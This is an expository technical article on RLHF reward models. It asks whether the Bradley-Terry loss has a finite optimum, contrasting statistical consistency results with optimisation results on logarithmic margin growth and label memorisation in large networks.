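# Optimisation dynamics of neural reward models in RLHF and whether training reaches a finite optimum

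## How reward models are trained and what a finite optimum is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Those judgements are slow and costly to collect, so developers first train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that receive high rewards. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the method with the success of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one part of post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

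Training a reward model means lowering a loss, which measures how badly the rewards fit the labels. Statistical theorists usually assume that this loss has a finite optimum, a set of finite rewards at which the loss is lowest. With a large network and only one label for each pair of responses, there can be no finite optimum, and the rewards then keep growing for as long as training runs. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because they consider different losses and lengths of training.

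### From a comparison to a trained policy

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. It has three steps. OpenAI first trained its GPT-3 model to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. For a further 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses each, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters trained on those pairs. In the last step the language model, which at this stage goes by the name of policy, answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises is the average of

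r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, π is the policy and π₀ is the model from the first step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from π₀. Its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and β is the KL coefficient.

A single comparison contains very little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't record how strongly, or how many other people would agree.

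Some researchers record how strong each preference is, then discard that information before training. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two responses at each turn. The worker picked one to continue with and recorded how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight. Each pair came from one worker's conversation, so only that worker labelled it.

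People often disagree about which of two responses is better. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. So it makes sense to treat each label as one draw from a probability distribution over the two choices. The reward model should recover the probability of each choice, but a single label gives little information about it.

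The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. *Reward Modeling*, Lambert's chapter in the same book, describes the default design, in which the network reads the prompt and response, and a small linear layer turns its internal state at the final token into one number. That state is a vector with 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, according to Liu and colleagues. Training normally adjusts the whole network along with the new layer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built this way from a 72-billion-parameter model.

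### The Bradley-Terry loss

Nearly all of these models share one loss, which comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing p = e^r lets the reward r take any value, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives

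P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a labelled pair, the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one is the margin, m. It equals the log of the odds that the model gives to the label. Chess ratings work on the same principle, and a margin of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

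To fit the rewards, one looks for those that make the observed labels as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is the product of the terms σ(m). Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the n pairs gives the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(mᵢ) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ))

The slope of one pair's loss with respect to its margin is σ(m) − 1, which is minus the probability that the model still gives to the response the labeler rejected. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, carry this through to the network's parameters θ:

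∇L = (σ(m) − 1) · ∇(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The first factor, the prediction error, shrinks quickly towards zero as the margin grows but stays negative at every finite margin, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly still contributes a small push towards a larger margin. The second factor measures how far a change in the parameters moves the two rewards apart. For the final linear layer, its size equals the distance between the two responses' internal vectors. Two proofs that differ by one wrong step can have nearly the same vector, which makes the update weak even if the model ranks them incorrectly. Xie and colleagues found the smallest average gradients on the reasoning pairs of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Margins on different pairs therefore need not grow at similar rates.

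The loss depends only on differences between rewards. Adding a constant c to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the margin unchanged, since (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. It also doesn't affect which policy is best, because it adds the same amount to every policy's average reward on that prompt. OpenAI used this freedom to shift InstructGPT's rewards so that the human-written demonstrations scored zero on average. A "finite optimum" can therefore only be a statement about margins, or about rewards after fixing one response per prompt at zero. Multiplying the rewards by a constant, however, does change the margins.

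### Two losses, and two kinds of minimum

There are two losses to keep apart, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, define them side by side. The training loss is the L above, an average over the labels that someone actually collected. The population loss is the average over the whole distribution from which pairs and labels come. If people prefer A to B with true probability p, that pair contributes

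−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

to the population loss, where m is now r_A − r_B. Both possible labels count here, each in proportion to how often people give it. The training loss has the same form, except that the observed share of labels for A stands in place of p. With one label that share is either 0 or 1, however divided people really are.

The other distinction is between a minimum that a function attains and a lower bound that it only approaches. The squared loss (m − 1)² attains its minimum at m = 1, and training can settle there. The function log(1 + e^(−m)) is positive for every m and approaches zero as m increases. Its greatest lower bound, or infimum, is zero, but no finite m gives that value.

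The same holds for a whole dataset if the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the model gives every labelled pair a positive margin. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) gives the argument for linear models with the logistic loss, which is the same function as the reward model's loss. If a setting gets every label right, multiplying its weights by t multiplies every margin by t, so the loss tends to zero as t increases but never reaches it. The argument also applies to a reward model with a linear output layer, since scaling that layer alone scales all the margins. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) contrast this with the squared loss, noting that the weights must grow without bound to drive the logistic loss towards zero on separable data.

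### One pair of responses

All of this shows up with a single prompt and two responses. Suppose ten people compare A with B and seven choose A. With m = r_A − r_B, the average loss is

0.7 · log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.3 · log(1 + e^m)

and its slope is σ(m) − 0.7. The slope is zero where σ(m) = 0.7, which means m = ln(7/3), about 0.85. Below that value the seven labels for A outweigh the other three and raise the margin, and above it the three labels for B pull it back. This is a finite optimum. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on image generators that also covers RLHF, makes the general point that minimising this loss brings the predicted win probability into line with the raters' actual win rate.

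If all ten people choose A, or if only one person labels the pair and chooses A, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). This loss keeps falling as the margin m grows, so no finite margin minimises it.

| Margin | Predicted probability of A | Loss if A won its only label | Slope of that loss | Loss if A won 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | −0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.357 | −0.30 | 0.611 |
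| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | −0.12 | 0.727 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 | 1.507 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | −0.00005 | 3.000 |

The last column is also the population loss for a pair on which 70% of people prefer A. When a contested pair like this has a single label, training lowers the loss in the third column, while the last column measures how well the result matches people in general. Both losses fall until the margin reaches 0.85. Beyond that, the training loss keeps falling, but the population loss rises by about 0.3 for each further unit of margin.

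The single label may also favour the worse response. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first with the second a thousand times and the first with the third once. That one label favours the first response with probability 0.73, which makes the best-fitting margin between the two plus infinity, and the third with probability 0.27, which makes it minus infinity. The true margin is 1. The thousand other comparisons don't help because they contain no information about the third response. If the set of responses is fixed, more labels on every compared pair solve the problem, under conditions given by the statistical theory. It is doubtful that a language model's training data ever look like this, because almost every response in them is new.

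A neural network has less freedom to set its margins than this example does, because the margins all depend on shared parameters and similar responses tend to get similar rewards. These constraints can produce a finite optimum only if they leave the network unable to fit some of the labels.

### Calibration

A reward model's accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, so it depends only on the sign of each margin. Calibration also depends on the margin's size. A model is calibrated if, when it predicts a probability of 0.7, people prefer the favoured response 70% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally for rankings of any length, of which pairs are the case that matters for RLHF. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward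 models, computes it by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gaps between the mean prediction and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

Doubling every reward leaves accuracy unchanged, because no margin changes sign, but it alters calibration. A margin of 0.85 becomes 1.69, which raises the predicted probability from 0.70 to 0.84. Doubling again raises it to 0.97, even though three in ten people still prefer the other response. A model can therefore become badly overconfident without any change in its score on a ranking benchmark.

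In practice, better-calibrated reward models are often more accurate too. Thies and colleagues found a strong but imperfect link between the two on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses. The link was weakest in mathematics and in following precise instructions. Anthropic's early reward models typically trained for a single pass over the data. Those trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, which means that their margins were if anything too small. This is evidence against expecting runaway rewards in every reward model.

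### What "unbounded" means

Margins grow without bound if, for any limit, a long enough training run takes them past it. They can still be small at any particular moment, and they can grow slowly. For linear models on separable data, Soudry and colleagues prove that margins grow only logarithmically with the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in the length of a run adds roughly the same amount.

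According to Lambert, reward models are most commonly trained for one epoch, meaning one pass over the data, and *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that training for longer gave worse results. A reward model can therefore have ordinary margins when training stops, even though its training loss has no finite optimum. Whether a finite optimum exists depends on the labels, the network and the loss, and even if one exists, gradient training may not reach it. Where none exists, what matters in practice is how large the margins have grown when training ends.

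## The statistical view: the loss has a finite optimum that more data approaches

Statisticians have good reason to expect a finite optimum. As in the earlier example of the 70% majority, the population loss on a pair is lowest when the model predicts the true probability p. The margin is then log(p / (1 − p)), which is finite whenever p lies strictly between 0 and 1. A 99% majority gives a margin of 4.6, and a 99.99% majority gives only 9.2. People disagree, misread and misclick, so probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 should be rare. On this view, a reward model whose margins grow without bound has too few labels.

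If the preference probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model with true rewards r*, setting r = r* gives every pair its best margin at once, even though the pairs share rewards, and so minimises the population loss. This minimiser is unique up to a constant added to all the rewards, provided that the compared pairs link all the responses, directly or through other responses. The second derivative of a pair's loss with respect to its margin m is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is positive at every finite margin, so the loss curves upwards in every direction that changes a compared margin. When the pairs link all the responses, only shifting all the rewards equally leaves every compared margin unchanged.

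Maximum likelihood estimation, or minimising the training loss, is then consistent, meaning that it recovers r* as labels accumulate. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) gives a short proof for a fixed set of responses. By the law of large numbers, the observed shares of wins converge to the true probabilities. The estimated rewards depend continuously on those shares, so they converge to the rewards that fit the true probabilities exactly. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

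*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) lists six consistency results of this kind, all for data that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The loss can have a finite optimum even when the data don't follow that model. Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of rewards reproduces those probabilities, but the population loss still has a finite minimum because each response sometimes beats each of the others. This follows from a condition that the mathematician Lester Ford published in 1957.

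### Ford's condition

The comparisons form a directed graph, with an arrow from one response to another if the first has beaten the second at least once. Finite rewards minimise the training loss, and are unique up to an additive constant, exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives an equivalent condition: however the responses are divided into two non-empty groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other.

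The condition is necessary. If group X never lost to group Y, adding t to the reward of everything in X leaves the margins inside each group unchanged and increases every margin between the groups by t in favour of the labelled winner. The loss keeps falling as t rises, so no finite rewards minimise it. If the two groups were never compared, the loss doesn't change, and the gap between them can be anything.

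The condition is also sufficient. Suppose the graph of K responses is strongly connected, and let R be the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. Then a chain of at most K − 1 wins leads from the lowest-reward response to the highest, with each response beating the next. The reward rises by R along this chain, so in at least one step a response beat another whose reward is higher by R/(K − 1) or more. A label with margin −x adds log(1 + e^x) to the loss, which is more than x, so the summed loss exceeds R/(K − 1). Equal rewards give a loss of only n log 2, so rewards with R above (K − 1) · n · log 2 cannot minimise the loss. The loss is continuous, so it attains its minimum in the bounded region that remains, and its upward curvature makes that minimum unique.

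The same argument works for the population loss, with true probabilities in place of counts. If every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, each compared pair has arrows in both directions, so a finite optimum exists as long as the pairs link all the responses. The result holds for the circular preferences above.

When the graph is strongly connected, Ernst Zermelo's 1929 algorithm converges to the optimum from any positive starting point, according to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026). The algorithm repeatedly recomputes each strength from the observed wins and the current strengths. Butler and Whelan warn that when such a procedure reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some of the estimates don't exist.

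The optimum can be finite even with only one label per pair. Suppose 100 equally good responses are each compared once with every other, giving 4,950 independent labels. A theorem in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) guarantees that Ford's condition then holds with probability at least 0.8. The actual probability is practically 1, because random results create many cycles. About 1,800 comparisons spread in this way would be enough for the theorem. The result depends on each response being compared with many others and sometimes losing.

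Albert and Anderson (1984) give a more general version of the condition for logistic regression, and Butler and Whelan apply it to paired comparisons. A finite optimum exists if the data overlap, meaning that no setting of the weights gives at least one training example a positive margin and none a negative margin. In quasi-complete separation, the intermediate case between overlap and separable data, such settings exist but all of them leave some margins at zero. The loss then can't approach zero, but it still has no finite minimiser.

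For example, suppose A and B have each beaten the other once, and both always beat C. The best margin between A and B is zero, but their margins over C grow without limit, so one disagreement in the data doesn't make every margin finite. In general, the fitted probability for a pair lies strictly between 0 and 1 if chains of wins run both ways between the two responses. If chains run only one way, the fitted probability that the response at the winning end is preferred goes to 1. If no chain connects them, the data don't determine the probability.

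### Four responses to one prompt

If one of InstructGPT's contractors ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, all six pairwise comparisons agree with the ranking, so they contain no cycle. If each response also has its own separate reward, the loss has no finite optimum. With rewards of 3t, 2t, t and 0, the average loss is 0.207 at t = 1 and 0.0034 at t = 5, and it keeps falling towards zero as t grows. The same is true of any longer single ranking.

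Whether an extra label makes the optimum finite depends on which preference it records. Suppose a seventh label prefers D to A. The arrows now form a cycle through all four responses, and the optimal rewards are about 0.78, 0.57, −0.57 and −0.78, so the largest margin is 1.56. If the seventh label prefers C to B instead, the margin between B and C goes to zero, but A's reward still rises without limit and D's still falls without limit.

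Most preference data don't contain one such contradiction within a prompt. In Anthropic's early data, each pair of responses gives one arrow, and no arrow points back. If every response has its own separate reward, Ford's condition fails for almost every prompt. The statistical view therefore has to rely on what the responses have in common.

### Features shared across prompts

A reward model's final layer computes each response's reward as a weighted sum η·φ of the features φ in the network's internal vector, rather than storing a separate number for each response. If training adjusts only that layer, fitting the weights η is a logistic regression on the differences φ_preferred − φ_rejected, as Liu and colleagues point out. Whether a finite optimum exists then depends on the overlap condition rather than on Ford's graph. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons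 with covariates* (2025) connects the two by showing that its general condition for a model with features reduces to strong connectivity when the features are absent.

Shared features can create a finite optimum even if no response appears twice. For example, a dataset might have 100 prompts with one labelled pair each. In each pair, only one response cites a source, and that response wins in 70 of the 100 pairs. If the model has a single weight w, the reward for citing a source, then the average loss is the same as for the earlier pair on which seven of ten people chose A, with w in place of the margin. It is therefore also lowest at w = 0.85. Although each pair has only one label, the labels still conflict because 70 of them favour a higher w and 30 favour a lower one.

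Contradictions become less likely as the number of weights grows. If there are no more pairs than weights, and the feature differences are linearly independent, some choice of weights gives every pair a margin of exactly 1, whatever the labels, so the data are separable. GPT-2's smallest version has 768 features and GPT-3 has 12,288, while InstructGPT's rankings gave at least 198,000 pairs, from labelers who often disagreed. A linear layer on LLaMA 7B's 4,096 fixed features probably could not fit all of those pairs, and its training loss would then have a finite optimum.

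This is the best case for the statistical view as applied to language models, but it assumes the features stay fixed. Training normally adjusts the whole network, so the features can change until they separate pairs they previously could not.

### Convergence rates for neural reward models

Even when the loss has a finite optimum, a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with ranking chatbots in public arenas, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or about 26,000 each. Reward modelling typically has N/2 comparisons for N responses. Estimating a separate score for each response from random comparisons takes on the order of N log N comparisons. For 100,000 responses, that is over a million comparisons, but only 50,000 are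 available.

The newest results for separate scores don't close this gap. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that maximum likelihood estimates all the rewards accurately at once, even on quite irregular graphs. When the pairs are chosen at random, their result requires each response to be compared with many more than (log K)² others, where K is the number of responses. For 100,000 responses, (log K)² is about 130, but each response in InstructGPT's data was compared with between three and eight others, all on the same prompt.

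Sun and colleagues therefore treat the reward as an unknown smooth function of a known embedding, a vector of d numbers that represents the prompt and response. They prove that a neural network trained on n comparisons predicts the preference probabilities with an error of order

n^( −(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d) )

times factors that depend on the network's depth and the logarithm of n. Here β is the smoothness of the true reward, roughly the number of derivatives it has. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how rare near-certain preferences are: the chance that a pair's true probability falls below t must be at most a constant times t^α. So the theorem doesn't forbid lopsided pairs, but for a fast rate there must be few of them.

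This term shrinks much more slowly with more data when the dimension d is large. With β = 2, α = 1 and d = 10, ten times as much data cuts it by 48%. With d = 4,096, the cut is about 0.2%, and the logarithmic factors grow by more than that. The theorem does not use any simpler structure that the embeddings may have. It proves that the error eventually vanishes, but it is not a useful guide to how much data a language model's reward model needs.

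Three of its other assumptions bear directly on whether there is a finite optimum.

- **The network's weights.** Every weight must lie between −1 and 1, and only a limited number may differ from zero. For a network of given size this bounds the rewards, and the training loss then attains a minimum even on separable data. Ordinary reward training sets no such limits.
- **The measure of error.** The usual measure is the KL divergence between the true and the predicted preference probabilities, which equals the excess population loss. An infinite margin on a contested pair makes it infinite. Sun and colleagues avoid this by capping the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. With a cap of 5, an infinite margin on a 70/30 pair counts as an error of only 1.25.
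- **The result of training.** The fitted network must come close to the lowest training loss that the restricted class can reach. The proof doesn't say how gradient descent gets there. In their own experiments, Sun and colleagues stopped training after three epochs without improvement.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, use a more demanding measure of error, the average squared error of the rewards themselves. For N comparisons, they bound it by a term of order N^(−β/(d+2β)), again with logarithmic factors. They assume that the true rewards are smooth and have a finite range, and that every prompt offers the same finite set of possible responses. The comparisons must also link those responses well enough, however large N becomes, so the guarantee fails if some responses hardly ever appear in a comparison. They do not analyse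 the optimisation of the network.

Their simulations test the theory in a setting that suits it. Each prompt is a list of ten random numbers with two possible responses, and the true margin never exceeds 4, so no preference is more certain than 98%. They trained networks of many sizes on 16,384 comparisons. Increasing the size at first led to better choices of response, and many sizes did nearly equally well, but the largest networks did worse. This is the usual statistical trade-off between a model too small to represent the reward and one large enough to fit the noise. It is a reasonable argument for choosing the network's size carefully, though developers of reward models usually start from a large pretrained language model.

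### What the bounded-reward assumption does

Most of these proofs assume that the rewards lie within a known or at least finite range. They need this because the Bradley-Terry loss becomes almost flat at large margins, where even large errors in the reward make almost no difference to the loss. The curvature of the loss, σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), is 1/4 at a margin of zero and about 1/22,000 at a margin of 10.

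| True margin | Curvature of the loss | Extra population loss if the fitted margin is 2 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0.434 |
| 2 | 1/9.5 | 0.130 |
| 5 | 1/150 | 0.0076 |
| 10 | 1/22,000 | 0.00005 |

A typical proof first shows that the fitted model's population loss is close to the lowest possible. It then converts this into a bound on the error in the rewards by dividing by the smallest curvature of the loss anywhere in the allowed range of margins, as in the bound from Luo and colleagues. If the range allows margins up to 10, the bound is about 5,500 times looser than it would be with a curvature of 1/4. With no limit on the margins, the smallest curvature is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. The proof also requires the fitted network's margins to stay inside the range, which ordinary training does not enforce.

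Sun and colleagues meet the same difficulty when they convert errors in probability into errors in reward. Their bound contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), the reciprocal of the curvature, where p is some value between the true and predicted probabilities. They conclude that annotators should compare responses of similar quality. This makes statistical sense, because a label provides the most information about the size of the margin when the responses are close in quality.

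Bounding the rewards also guarantees that an estimate exists, as Bong and Rinaldo note, even for data that violate Ford's condition. But the bound may then determine the size of the estimate. If all rewards must lie between −B and B, and one response beats another in their only comparison, the best-fitting margin between them is 2B. Doubling B doubles this margin even though the data haven't changed, so the finite optimum doesn't measure how strongly people prefer the winning response.

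Bong and Rinaldo regard a known bound on the rewards as unrealistic for large rankings, and show that one can do without it. Their condition weights each comparison by the curvature of the loss at its true margin, so comparisons between very unequal responses count for little, and requires the weighted comparisons to link all the responses strongly enough. Replacing an assumption about the largest possible reward with one about the design of the comparisons is an improvement, but isolated pairs still fail the condition because they don't link all the responses.

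### When coverage thins as the data grow

The strongest objection to the statistical view is a three-response example from Zhu and colleagues, in which the third response is compared only once, with the first. Ford's condition requires the third response to have both a win and a loss, which one comparison can't provide. Its estimated reward is therefore always infinite, and 27% of the time it has the wrong sign. With ten comparisons between the two, the chance of an infinite estimate would be only about 4%.

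Zhu and colleagues state two theorems that at first seem to contradict each other. Theorem 2.1 is the consistency result. If the true rewards and the probability of comparing each pair are fixed, and one reward is set to zero, then the probability that any estimated reward is off by more than a given amount goes to zero as the number of comparisons n goes to infinity. The compared pairs must also link all the responses, a condition that is missing from the theorem's statement but mentioned in a remark in the appendix.

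Theorem 2.2 shows, by contrast, that for every n above 500 there is a three-response problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the estimate's population loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by an arbitrarily large amount. In the construction, each of the n comparisons is between the first and third responses with probability 1/n, and between the first and second otherwise. The third response appears exactly once with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 0.36. It wins that comparison with probability above 0.26, so the probability that it appears once and wins is at least 0.09.

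Theorem 2.1 keeps the probability of the rare pair fixed as the dataset grows. If that probability is 1/500, the pair appears on average once in 500 comparisons and 100 times in 50,000, and eventually both responses win some. In Theorem 2.2 the pair becomes rarer as the dataset grows, so it appears once on average however large n is. Consistency allows infinite estimates at every finite n as long as their probability goes to zero, but in Theorem 2.2 it does not.

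Theorem 2.2 is less alarming for a training run of ordinary length than the phrase "as much as one likes" suggests, because the excess loss is unlimited only when the margin is infinite. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 10 in the wrong direction, the population loss rises by only about 0.007, since the rare pair makes up a thousandth of the comparisons. The ranking is still wrong, however, and a policy that picks the response with the highest reward will pick the wrong one. A low average loss on held-out comparisons would not reveal the mistake.

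Preference data for language models more closely resemble the setting of Theorem 2.2. New labels usually come with new prompts and new responses, so collecting more data adds responses about as fast as it adds comparisons. When each response has its own separate reward, the share of the data that bears on any one response keeps shrinking, and if each response appears in only one comparison, an infinite estimate is certain. Zhu and colleagues describe their example as a model of the case where the number of samples is comparable to the number of parameters, and propose iterative data smoothing, a different training method, to deal with it.

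A defender of the statistical view can reply that the data needs to cover features rather than individual answers. A particular answer about South African politics may appear once, but features such as citing a source or admitting uncertainty appear thousands of times, so Theorem 2.1 can apply to their weights. This argument is sound if the number of features stays fixed or grows much more slowly than the number of labels. For a network with billions of parameters, it holds only if something stops the network from fitting each label separately.

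## The optimisation view: on distinct labelled pairs the rewards grow without limit

Researchers who study optimisation doubt that anything in ordinary training stops a large network from fitting each label separately. If the network fits them all, the training loss has no finite optimum, and gradient descent keeps lowering the loss by raising the margins. Under plain gradient descent the margins grow logarithmically, slowly enough that a reward model can look as though it has settled.

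### One pair with one label

Suppose one pair has one label, and its margin m is the only parameter. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps, m changes at a speed equal to minus the slope of its loss:

dm/dt = 1 − σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

The time t corresponds to the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^m and integrating from m = 0 at t = 0 gives

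m + e^m = t + 1

Once the margin m passes about 3, the exponential term dominates and m is close to ln t. The margin is 2.2 at t = 10, about 4.6 at t = 100 and 9.2 at t = 10,000. It grows without limit, but it doesn't reach 20 until t is about 485 million.

In a network, each step changes many parameters at once, and the speed is multiplied by the squared length of the margin's gradient. If that factor is 100, the margin reaches a given value 100 times sooner, so t = 100 does not mean 100 steps. If developers lower the step size during a run, t is the sum of the step sizes.

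### Linear models

If training adjusts only the final layer, each pair's margin is η·x, where η is the layer's weight vector and x is the pair's feature difference. Suppose the data are separable, so that some weights η* get every label right. Soudry and colleagues give a short proof that η cannot converge to a finite value. Adding a small positive multiple of η* to any finite η raises every margin and lowers every pair's loss, so the gradient is never zero. But gradient descent with a small enough step size always drives the gradient towards zero, which can happen only if every margin goes to infinity.

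Their main theorem describes the path that the weights take:

η(t) = η̂ · ln t + ρ(t)

Here η̂ is the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The length of η therefore grows without limit, while its direction approaches that of η̂. This direction is the maximum-margin separator that a support vector machine finds, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible among weight vectors of the same length.

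Training finds this separator, even though it isn't written into the loss, because the gradient from a pair with margin m shrinks roughly as e^(−m). A pair with a margin of 5 therefore has a gradient about 150 times as large as one with a margin of 10. Late in training, almost all of the change in the weights comes from the pairs with the smallest margins, and the weights line up with a combination of those pairs' feature differences. Pairs that are easier to separate get larger margins. If η̂ gives a pair a margin of 2, its margin in training grows like 2 ln t.

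The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only in proportion to 1/ln t. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of 1,000, while the error in the direction halves.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that under losses such as the logistic loss, the weights have a limiting direction but no limiting point, whereas under losses such as the squared loss they can converge to a point. The limiting direction determines how a linear reward model ranks responses, but it does not determine the scale of the rewards, which affects both calibration and the effect of the KL penalty. The time at which training ends sets that scale.

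Real training often uses steps too large for Soudry and colleagues' proof, and the loss then oscillates as it falls. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that with the logistic loss any constant step size still gives logarithmic growth and the same limiting direction, under mild conditions on the data. This result does not extend to the exponential loss e^(−m), which many proofs about networks use because it is simpler. On a two-example dataset that Wu and colleagues construct, large steps send that loss to infinity.

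### Ten comparisons with a shared feature

Training on separable data can stay near a finite value for a long time before leaving it. In a ten-pair version of the earlier example about citing sources, the response with a source wins seven times. With a single weight w for citing a source, the loss is again lowest at w = 0.85.

Now give each comparison a private feature of size 0.1 with its own weight vᵢ. It could be a turn of phrase that appears only in that comparison's preferred response. The margins are

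w + 0.1·vᵢ for the seven pairs in which the response with a source won

−w + 0.1·vᵢ for the other three

Setting w = 0 and every vᵢ = 10 gives all ten pairs a margin of 1. This makes the data separable, so there is no longer a finite optimum.

Gradient flow on the average loss, starting with all weights at zero, has two very different time scales. While the private weights are still negligible, the shared weight follows dw/dt = 0.7 − σ(w). Near w = 0.85, the slope of σ is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the gap between w and 0.85 shrinks on a time scale of 1/0.21, or about 5 units of time.

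Each private weight gets a push from its own pair only. That pair makes up a tenth of the average loss, and its feature has size 0.1, so vᵢ grows at a speed of 0.01 times the pair's error, 1 − σ(mᵢ). What matters for the margin is 0.1·vᵢ, which grows ten times more slowly still, at 0.001 times the error. The time scale is therefore about 1,000 units. Solving the equations gives:

| Time t | Shared weight w | Predicted chance that a source wins, from w alone | Margin of the seven | Margin of the three | Training loss |
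|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.618 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.607 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.590 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.441 |
| 10,000 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.092 |
| 100,000 | 2.29 | 0.91 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 0.009 |

At t = 100 the shared weight w is close to the right answer, but it has not converged. The three outvoted pairs have the largest errors, so their private weights grow fastest. As the model memorises these three labels, their pull on w weakens and w begins to rise. At about t = 1,530 the model gets all ten labels right. From then on every margin grows, and w rises like 0.4 ln t. The predicted probability that a new response with a source will win therefore keeps rising and becomes less accurate.

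The 7-to-3 split still determines the gap between the two groups' margins, which tends to about 0.85, the old optimum. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this for logistic regression, in which the weights grow without limit along the maximum-margin direction and converge to a finite point in the directions perpendicular to it.

The length of the pause near 0.85 depends on how strongly the model can tell individual pairs apart. For n pairs with private features of size s, the slow time scale is n/s². It would be 100,000 units with s = 0.01 instead of 0.1, and 10 units with s = 1, which would leave almost no pause.

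According to the formula, memorising the labels takes more steps on a larger dataset, and at a fixed batch size each epoch also takes proportionally more steps. Memorisation therefore takes about the same number of epochs whatever the size of the dataset, while learning the shared feature takes fewer epochs as the dataset grows. This favours training for a single epoch.

### Why a large network can fit every label

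InstructGPT's reward model had about 30,000 parameters for every training pair. Two different texts almost always produce different internal vectors, and whatever is unique to one pair can serve as a feature for that pair alone. A small change in the parameters changes the margins almost linearly. When training adjusts every layer, each parameter therefore acts somewhat like a feature in a linear model, which gives the network far more features than pairs.

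The best evidence that this happens with real networks comes from random labels, which no shared feature can predict. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) cites experiments in which image classifiers easily fitted such labels, and proofs that gradient descent can fit its training data if the network is wide enough. Preference labels are much less random, so a network that can memorise random labels should also be able to fit a preference dataset in which 30% of labels go against the majority.

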